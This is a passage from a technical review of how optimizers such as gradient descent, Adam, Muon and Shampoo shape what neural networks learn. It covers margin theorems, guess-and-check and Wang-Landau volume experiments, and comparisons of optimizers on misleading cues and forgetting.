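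Both equations follow from the product of the two layers. Under gradient flow, each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's strength and to the remaining error, so a small component grows exponentially at rate s. Under spectral flow, each layer grows by a fixed amount per unit time regardless of the error, so the product grows at a rate that does not depend on s.

For two components of strengths 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001, the times needed to reach half of the final strength are:

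| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Spectral flow | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The rows use different units of time, so times can be compared only within a row. When gradient flow has learned half of the strong component, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one. Spectral flow learns all of the weak component before it has learned half of the strong one.

In this setting the order of learning does not affect the final network, because the components do not compete and both methods eventually learn all of them. Order changes the final solution when learning one feature removes the error that would have trained another. In the equation 2·w1 + w2 = 1, for example, the stronger feature, trained through squares, leaves almost no error to train the weaker one. Order also matters when training stops early, because gradient descent may not have learned the weaker components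 at all, while spectral descent has learned part of each.

Dragutinović and colleagues extend the comparison to a simplified transformer with linear attention and several parallel attention heads. Gradient flow learns the heads one by one, while spectral flow learns them together. The researchers argue that sequential learning can help a network find structure shared between tasks, but can also make it rely on a strong, misleading feature.

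Random noise from small batches partly restores the sequential order in Muon, as Jacobs and Burkholz show. A sign usually discards the size of a gradient, but the average sign of a noisy gradient does not. If the true gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the sign is positive 54% of the time and averages 0.08. Doubling the gradient doubles the average to 0.16. When noise dominates, the average update is thus roughly proportional to the gradient, and strong components again grow faster. The equation for spectral flow becomes, after a change of time scale,

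dθ/dt = √θ (s − θ)

In two-layer networks the separation between strong and weak components is weaker than under gradient flow, but it increases with depth.

Noise also changes the two-by-two comparison by making the architecture matter under sign descent. Jacobs and Burkholz prove that sign descent on a two-layer version of the weights, with strong noise and a small initialization, favours the solution with the smallest sum of |w|^(3/2). For the equation 2·w1 + w2 = 1, that solution is (4/9, 1/9), which predicts 0.11 for the new input. When sign descent trains w directly under the same noise, its average path is that of gradient descent, which predicts 0.20. The architecture has no effect under sign descent in the table above because the gradients there are nearly noise-free. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, so the interaction between optimizer and architecture depends on the batch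 size.

It is less clear how much this matters in large networks. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a language model with 162 million parameters using Muon and measured its effective rank, which estimates how many directions its weight matrices use. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only about 0.6%, but in an image transformer, the effective rank of the matrices that control attention rose by about 42% between the smallest and largest batches.

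### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Classification needs a different analysis because its usual losses never reach zero. A linear classifier assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every training example correctly, in which case many do. The margin of such a w is

min over i of y_i (w·x_i) / ‖w‖

where y_i is the label of example x_i. With the Euclidean norm, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

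Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. The argument starts from the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which is positive for every finite w. Once w classifies every example correctly, scaling up w lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge.

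As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−y w·x). An example with a score of 10 then has about 22,000 times the influence of one with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, come to dominate the gradient, and the direction of w becomes a combination of them with no negative coefficients. That is precisely the condition that characterizes the maximum-margin classifier. The weights after t steps are

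w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t.

The theorem requires linearly separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a sufficiently small step size. It holds for any starting weights, because their influence vanishes as w grows. But convergence is slow. The loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t for almost all datasets. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would normally stop long before this limit, when the starting weights still matter.

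Gunasekar and colleagues generalized the theorem to steepest descent under any norm. With the exponential loss and small enough steps, the weights of a linear model reach the largest margin measured in the optimizer's norm. This correspondence between optimizers and norms is exact here but fails for the squared loss. Sign descent favours the largest margin relative to the max-norm, and coordinate descent the largest relative to the sum of absolute values.

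### Adam and Muon in theory and in practice

Adam is not exactly steepest descent, so it needed its own proof. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without ε converges to the same max-norm margin as sign descent in two-class linear classification. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this result to any number of classes and proves that spectral descent maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm.

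The small constant ε in Adam's denominator can change these limits. As a classifier trains, its gradients shrink towards zero, so ε eventually dominates the denominator. Every weight then has nearly the same step size, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Adam with a nonzero ε first approached the max-norm margin and later shifted towards the Euclidean one. They consider the later phase unrealistic for the very small values of ε that practitioners use.

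Batch size also affects which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that Adam with one example per batch can lose its max-norm preference. On random Gaussian data, it ended closer to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. The classifier it converges to solves a margin problem whose norm depends on the data, so no single norm describes Adam in general.

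Muon's usual implementation has a similar complication. It divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, typically 10^−7, and applies a polynomial five times to bring the singular values close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that in linear classification this version eventually selects the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the singular values entering the polynomial are close to zero. The polynomial is almost linear there, so applying it five times multiplies all the singular values by nearly the same factor instead of making them equal. The paper also shows that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount, which becomes negligible compared with the weights as they grow.

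One of their examples has a single training input, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so it gives the same numbers as the equation above. Gradient descent favours diagonal weights in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, and exact Muon favours equal weights. If ε is 0, five applications of the standard polynomial give a ratio of first weight to second between 5/9 and 3/4, so the weaker feature receives the larger weight. If ε is positive, the ratio gradually moves to 2, its value under gradient descent.

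Wu and colleagues prove that Muon can recover its spectral preference if the number of times it applies its polynomial grows with the logarithm of the training time. For Muon's usual polynomial, the proof also requires ε to change with the gradient. All these results assume that each step uses the full dataset and that training continues until the gradients vanish. Language models are trained on noisy batches for a limited number of steps, so they may never reach the stage where ε dominates.

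### Margins in nonlinear networks

The margin results extend to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without offsets multiplies its output by eight. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that gradient descent on such networks tends to maximize the margin, and Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction of the weights converges.

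Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, generalized the result to steepest descent under any norm, with infinitesimal steps and a loss with an exponential tail. For the exponential loss, the theorem applies once the total loss falls below 1, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

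minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every example

where θ contains all the weights and f is the network's output. These conditions are a test for a possible optimum. In a linear model, they identify the maximum-margin classifier, but a nonlinear network can have many KKT points, and some are not even locally optimal. The theorem therefore narrows down the possible solutions without determining which one training reaches.

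*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves corresponding results for Adam without ε and for exact Muon. Adam tends to KKT points for the max-norm, and Muon to KKT points for the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorems require a decaying learning rate, a smooth activation such as the square of ReLU, and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, each optimizer favoured the predicted margin, even with ordinary ReLU, for which the proof needs a further assumption. The theorems don't cover standard transformers, because residual connections break homogeneity.

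The norm in these results measures the size of a model's weights, but the model's behaviour depends on the function those weights compute. A function has a small margin in an architecture that needs large weights to compute it, and the same function may have a large margin in another architecture. Working out which functions an optimizer prefers therefore requires analysing the particular network. Vasudeva and colleagues do this for a two-layer ReLU network trained on simple clustered data. In their analysis, gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes, while sign descent learns a bent one.

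## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

Researchers can test what an optimizer contributes to generalization by removing it. In a procedure called guess and check, they draw all of a network's weights at random, check whether the network gets every training example right, and try again if it does not. This samples from P_B(f | S), the distribution over functions that fit the training set S when no optimizer is involved. If the resulting networks do as well on new data as trained ones, the optimizer is not the reason that networks generalize, but if trained networks do better, the optimizer contributes to generalization.

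The deep lifts theorem proves that guess and check can generalize under certain assumptions, but not that it matches SGD in practice. Comparing the two directly takes a lot of compute, because random labels for 16 images from two classes are all correct only about once in 65,000 tries, and for 32 images about once in four billion. Researchers therefore have to use tiny training sets or estimate the outcome of guess and check indirectly.

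### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared P_SGD(f | S) with P_B(f | S) one function at a time. Their main task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images until it made no errors, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers as a separate function, and repeated the training a million times to measure how often SGD reached each one.

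Guess and check is impractical for fitting 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated its results. As a network with random weights gets wider, its outputs on any set of images approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process, whose correlations depend on the architecture. The researchers could then use standard formulas to calculate the distribution of outputs on the test images, given the training labels.

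The two distributions were very similar. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about 10^−30. Test error averaged 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random sampling. The probabilities also correlated well for Adam and three other adaptive optimizers, for convolutional networks, and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

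SGD tends to find the same functions as random sampling. Mingard and colleagues suggest this happens because SGD will usually reach a function from more starting points if that function has a vastly larger share of weight space. This argument works only if the shares differ by many orders of magnitude. When the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, which made the shares more even, the agreement weakened as expected. Functions found by both methods then accounted for only 24% of the trained networks, and SGD's error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling.

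Optimizer settings also had smaller effects. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.1% to 2.7%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.1%. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate the question of why networks generalize at all from how tuning improves them, and they attribute generalization itself to the parameter-function map.

### The volume hypothesis and guess and check

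Also in 2020, Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods (*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*). All 13 trained classifiers generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the geometry of the loss mattered more than the choice of optimizer.

In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues developed this idea into the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It holds that weights that generalize well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. They found that both guess-and-check and a gradient-free search method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets.

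Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its loss is low and its gradients are tiny. SGD then barely changes the weights, so the decision boundary stays close to the training examples.

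Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using each method to collect 2,000 networks that fitted the data. With the original starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's starting weights to its number of inputs, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network multiplies the outputs for both classes equally, which leaves the classification unchanged. When SGD started from networks that guess and check had found, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the data.

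A second problem was how Chiang and colleagues compared networks. They matched networks by a normalized loss, because the ordinary loss falls whenever the weights of a network that already fits the training data grow. They normalized by dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' weight norms, which is unreliable when networks differ in width. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest rate at which the output changes with the input, measured on the training and test images. At equal loss, guess and check appeared to improve with width under the first normalization but get worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

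On that basis, wider networks did better under SGD but hardly changed under guess and check. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and the same or worse under SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their conclusion about depth is reasonable because the harm appears without an optimizer. The benefit of width is better described as an interaction between architecture and optimizer, since it requires both a wider network and SGD. All these results come from two-class problems with at most 32 training images.

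### Density estimates point the other way

One can estimate how much of weight space produces each combination of training and test performance, instead of guessing weights until a network fits. The logarithm of that volume is called entropy, by analogy with physics. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated it for a small network that separated points on a spiral. The most common kind of network that fit the training data had very high test accuracy. That accuracy increased with depth, whereas depth hurt generalization in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

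*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several tasks, using simulation techniques from molecular physics. At low training loss, typical networks generally matched or outperformed those trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and, in one example, faded at a width of 1,000 units. This supports the volume hypothesis and contradicts the finding that SGD is much better than random sampling.

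An optimizer can make generalization worse. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the memorizing phase to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as glass. In their account, gradient-based optimizers lower the loss so quickly that they trap the network in a solution that generalizes poorly, although solutions that generalize well occupy more of the parameter space.

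### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the size of the training set explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, while Pakman and colleagues describe the data in Yang and colleagues' experiments as plentiful. Pakman's team tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

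Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and volume is a count of settings. The base network had a convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubled the hidden layer from 64 to 128 units.

The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Nobody can check 2^75,958 settings, and a plain random walk would almost never reach the rare ones that fit. The Wang-Landau method, which physicists devised in 2001, corrects for rarity as it goes:

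1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and choose a factor f, initially about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f, and add one to its count of visits.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

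The walk visits common pairs more often at first, so their estimates rise and it becomes less likely to return to them. In the 27-setting unit, for example, "always 0" has 12 settings and "x1 and x2" has one. If the walk kept an estimate for each function, it would visit the two equally often only when the first estimate was 12 times the second. The estimates therefore settle at the right ratios, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy.

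Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. The longest run took 645 hours. They then found the test accuracy at which g peaks among networks with no training errors. Because g falls steeply on either side of the peak, sampling these networks at random would almost always give one with close to this test accuracy.

For comparison, they trained the same architectures with BinaryConnect, a gradient-based method for learning binary weights, using the Adam optimizer. One version computed each gradient from the full training set and the other from small batches. The researchers call the small-batch version SGD, although it uses Adam's update rule. Each cell below gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, full-batch training and small-batch training, in that order.

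| Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
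| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

On average, small-batch training beat random sampling by 23 percentage points with 30 images, 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Between 300 and 600 images, the small-batch advantage grew slightly in three of the six cases, but results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. The peaks in g also narrowed as the amount of data grew, so networks that fit the training data differed less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as the amount of data grows.

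The evidence for this resolution is incomplete. Gradient training did better in every case, so the experiments do not show typical networks matching trained ones. The trend also depends partly on measuring the advantage in percentage points rather than as a ratio of errors. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

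It is also unclear whether data size explains why the earlier studies disagree. Some of Yang and colleagues' training sets were small, with as few as 40 points in one task and 250 images in another. They also selected networks by low training loss, while Peleg and Hein required only correct answers. A network can answer every training example correctly with very little confidence, so the two criteria select different networks. That difference might account for some of the disagreement. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) still describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

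### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check and Wang-Landau sampling can't be used on larger networks, but researchers can estimate the volume of the region around one trained network. They move away from its weights in many random directions and measure how far they can go before its loss or behaviour changes by a set amount. In n dimensions, the volume depends on the average of the nth power of these distances, so a few long directions can account for most of it, and estimates from random directions are usually far too low.

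Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that Adam already stores. They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, and estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model. The volume hypothesis concerns the relative sizes of regions that fit the data, so the tiny probability does not refute it.

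In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of reaching any particular weights depends only on their loss and their probability under the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false, because it fails within a single basin, a region of weights from which training flows to the same low-loss area. Suppose a basin has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. After one unit of time, gradient flow shrinks an initially round cloud of weights by factors of e^10 and e^1, which leaves it about 8,000 times narrower in the steeper direction. A posterior with a flat prior would be only about three times narrower in that direction. Singular learning theory uses a less strict comparison, with a tempered posterior.

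Their more modest version applies only across basins. Training may favour some weights within a basin, but the chance that it ends in a given basin is proportional to that basin's share of the starting distribution. Volume could then predict how often each of two behaviours appears if they belong to different basins, but if both occur in the same basin, the optimizer's path could decide between them.

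Scherlis and Belrose also conjecture that adaptive optimizers such as Adam sometimes generalize worse than SGD because they partly undo the architecture's bias. They view these optimizers as approximations to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs instead of its weights. Simple functions would then lose some of the advantage of occupying more weight space. They did not test this conjecture, and the earlier comparison with a Gaussian process gives it little support, since Adagrad, another adaptive method, had an average error of 1.5% against SGD's 1.9%. However, the Adagrad run continued well after the network had fitted the data, so the choice of optimizer may not explain the whole difference.

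Volume distinguishes some networks that generalize well from ones that don't. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to fit its training data but perform poorly on other images. It had a smaller volume than a normally trained version, as the hypothesis predicts. But in a follow-up, their research group, EleutherAI, found that volume did not predict learning behaviour on modular addition. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks generalized.

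Solutions in larger low-loss regions sometimes generalize worse. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and measured the volume of the low-loss region around each, using only the loss on a small subset. All the networks fitted the subset, but those trained on more data had smaller volumes and were much more accurate than those trained on the subset alone. Good solutions therefore exist even when data are scarce, but training rarely finds them. Adding data helps because it shrinks the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones.

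### What these experiments imply for values

None of these studies measured a model's values. The sampling experiments used small classifiers and mostly tested them on data from the same source as the training data. The volume hypothesis, as stated, does not predict behaviour in other kinds of situations, because "generalizes well" only has meaning for a particular test. It also does not predict whether honesty or agreement takes up more of the parameter space that fits the divisor problems.

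Pakman and colleagues' trend does not directly show that the optimizer matters a great deal in fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning sets are small. Training a network from random weights on 600 images is not comparable to using 6,000 coding examples to fine-tune a model already trained on much of the internet. The number of examples may also be the wrong measure, because more divisor problems of the same kind would still not separate honesty from agreement.

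These results are also hard to apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained weights. Guess and check draws from the distribution used to initialize new networks, and the argument about basins assumes that training runs start all over weight space. The relevant volumes would be those that fine-tuning can reach from the pretrained weights, which these experiments did not measure.

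The results do suggest that if one value occupies far more of the reachable space than its rivals, changing the optimizer will probably not change which value the model learns. If two values occupy similar amounts, the optimizer and its settings could decide between them, as the weaker agreement with randomized labels suggests. Peleg and Hein's correction is also a reason to be careful with null results, since a badly chosen initialization had hidden a difference of more than 12 percentage points between SGD and guess and check.

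A version of the Wang-Landau experiment could test the prediction in a small network. Researchers could train the network on images in which the digit and the colour always give the same answer, then replace Q with the share of images on which it follows the colour when the two conflict. The peak of g would show which rule most networks that fit the training data use, and training the same architecture with several optimizers would show whether any of them favours a different rule.

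## Experiments that swap one optimizer for another

Swapping one optimizer for another takes much less compute than replacing the optimizer with random sampling, so researchers can do it in larger networks and on tasks where two interpretations of the training data lead to different answers. Mingard and colleagues found that Adam and SGD reach much the same functions when the test images resemble the training images. Larger differences appear when a test separates a misleading cue from the intended one, or measures how much a network has forgotten. Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret, however, because the choice of settings can determine which optimizer does better.

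### What makes a swap fair

A fair swap keeps the data, architecture and starting weights the same but tunes the settings separately for each optimizer. A learning rate of 0.1 is ordinary for SGD but usually ruins training with Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate however small its gradient is. The networks should also be compared at the same training loss. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour might only mean that one network had trained further.

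The best-known example of a comparison that depended on tuning is *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), which reported that Adam had worse validation accuracy than SGD on every deep learning task tested. Many researchers concluded that SGD finds solutions that generalize better. But the experiments tuned only the learning rate and how it decayed, and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Choi, Shallue and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with wider tuning in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), the optimizers' test errors were nearly identical.

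Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. A large ε gives every weight nearly the same step size, so Adam's update becomes

w_new ≈ w − (η/ε) m

SGD with momentum is a standard variant of SGD that follows a running average of past gradients. With the right settings, Adam can behave like momentum, and momentum can behave like plain SGD, so a perfectly tuned Adam can never do worse than either. The right settings might be too hard to find in practice, but Choi and colleagues found them with tens to hundreds of trials per task. In their experiments, Adam and its relatives never did worse than momentum or SGD. They also reversed the rankings in earlier papers by changing which settings they searched.

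*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that comparisons based on random searches over settings can exaggerate the role of tuning and make optimizers look worse than they are in practice. That is a reasonable concern when choosing an optimizer. For questions about inductive bias, it matters more that Adam's bias depends on ε, which can make it behave much like sign descent or like momentum.

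The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the researcher tunes for. Tuning Adam and SGD for accuracy on ordinary test data may produce two equally accurate networks that behave differently when cues conflict. Tuning directly on the conflict cases would instead show how well each optimizer can do when the researcher already knows which cue is right.

### Adam and SGD with a misleading cue

Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on images of handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. A red patch marked every 0, and a green patch marked every 1 and 2. A two-layer network had to tell the 0s from the other digits, and could use either the digit or the patch. They trained with each optimizer until the loss fell to 0.005, and this matched training loss makes the comparison one of the cleaner ones. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy fell to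 66.6% with SGD but only to 86% with Adam. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so its boundary was closer to linear.

A network trained with Adam can learn more useful internal features than one trained with SGD even when both give equally poor answers. In another task, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. On the hardest combination of digit and vehicle, networks trained with SGD were right 0.8% of the time and networks trained with Adam 14.2%, so both mostly followed the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit did not predict the label, and accuracy rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the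 training images, both optimizers scored below 1% before this retraining, but Adam was still 11 points ahead after it.

The size of Adam's advantage also depends on the starting weights. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam and SGD at similar training losses on an artificial task with a simple misleading rule and a complex correct one. Adam's test accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher than SGD's with one random initialization, but only 1.7 points higher with another. Under the first initialization, both optimizers picked up the misleading rule early, but Adam soon lost it while SGD kept it.

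They also fine-tuned pretrained models on four standard datasets with misleading correlations, and measured each model's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. On the two image datasets, the optimizers differed by less than the variation between runs. On the two language datasets, Adam scored much higher, with 67% against 54% at judging whether one sentence follows from another and 70% against 44% at recognizing toxic comments.

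Of these results, the toxicity one is closest to being about a value, because a model that follows the misleading cue treats a mention of gender, race or religion as a sign of toxicity. But it is weak evidence about optimizers. Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD on the language datasets, and the SGD model's average accuracy was also 11 points lower, so it may have been poorly trained.

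### Muon and the strength of the cue

Dragutinović and colleagues show that the benefit of an optimizer with less simplicity bias, such as Adam, depends on which misleading cue the data contain. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a different place for each of the ten classes, so that a convolutional network could classify every training image by the digit or by the pixel. They chose a separate learning rate for SGD, Adam and Muon, and tested the networks on images with no added pixel and on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit.

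When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The theory of learning order in linear networks predicts this reversal. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Muon learns both at about the same speed, so its accuracy depends less on which is stronger. Adam could also do worse than SGD on this task. This result is compatible with Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments if the coloured patch was the stronger feature there.

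Peak accuracy is a generous measure because it is taken at the point in training when a network does best on images that separate the two cues, and anyone who had such images could add them to the training data. But the networks also differed at the end of training. At the standard brightness, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD's preference was stable over a run ten times as long. A simple classifier attached to the last hidden layer could read both the digit and the pixel from either network, so both networks contained both features and the optimizer changed which one the network used.

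### Learning a shared rule or separate ones

Another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues tests how far a rule extends. A network receives one of four numbers from one of seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and must produce the right vector at one of seven outputs. Each source and output has its own layer of weights, and all share a middle hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-output combinations. The network can either learn one rule that works for every combination or memorize the 14.

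SGD and spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right vectors for the 35 combinations left out of training. The difference again comes from how fast each part of the network grows. A shared rule receives a gradient from every combination that uses it, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a rule that serves one combination. Spectral descent makes the updates equally strong, which removes this advantage. After training, the shared hidden layer had a rank of about four under SGD, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank under spectral descent.

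A small transformer gave a similar result under narrow conditions. It was trained to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested on steps of −2. With SGD it learned the unseen step almost as well as the step of 2, but with Muon, Adam or AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each update) it did not. SGD also failed after any one of three changes: using the cross-entropy loss, adding layer normalization, or adding the multilayer perceptrons that normally sit between attention layers. Language models have all three features, and the result depended on the combination of optimizer, architecture and training objective, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that SGD would find shared rules in an ordinary language model.

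Jacobs and Burkholz showed through an analysis of gradient noise that small batches can restore some of SGD's simplicity bias in Muon. They tested a related prediction on a 20-layer linear network whose correct solution had only five nonzero weights. Sign descent on the full dataset reached a low training loss, but its solution was spread over many weights and far from the correct one. With small batches, or with noise added to the gradients, sign descent recovered the five weights. Their image transformer also had a lower effective rank with smaller batches at every learning rate they tried, so the effect did not come from one badly chosen rate.

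This makes "Muon" a less precise label, just as ε does for Adam. It does not overturn the earlier failures, though. Dragutinović and colleagues already used small random batches of 64 images for the digits and 14 examples for the routing task. The noise in those experiments may have been too weak, since Jacobs and Burkholz's argument applies only when the noise is large compared with the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank in their transformers and did not test whether smaller batches help Muon extend a rule to unseen cases.

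### Shampoo, forgetting and the case for designing optimizers

An optimizer can also affect what a network keeps from earlier training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Adam ignores these relationships and adjusts each weight's step separately. Pascanu and colleagues argue that SGD and Adam therefore tend to overshoot and then correct, and that this wasted movement disturbs what the network has learned.

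A small network learned three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. All three optimizers started from the same weights and had their settings tuned separately. After the third version, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three versions. With every optimizer, training on each version stopped when test error was lowest, so Shampoo's advantage came mainly from forgetting less. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on through the digits. It kept some accuracy on earlier pairs with Shampoo, but with Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help.

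Networks trained with Shampoo used fewer dimensions to represent their inputs, whereas spectral descent produced a high-rank hidden layer in the routing experiment. This difference looks odd because Bernstein and Newhouse show that Shampoo without its running averages is spectral descent. However, Pascanu and colleagues measured the spread of a network's activations, while Dragutinović and colleagues measured the singular values of its weights. "Low rank" in one experiment therefore does not predict low rank, or good generalization, in another.

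Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They argue that an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer determines which of these training can reach. For example, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, can in principle carry out any computation, but gradients may vanish before training reaches some of the weights that would do it. They conclude that researchers should design optimizers to produce solutions with desirable properties, even if this makes them somewhat slower. They note that this matters most for large pretrained models, whose architecture is already fixed when somebody fine-tunes them.

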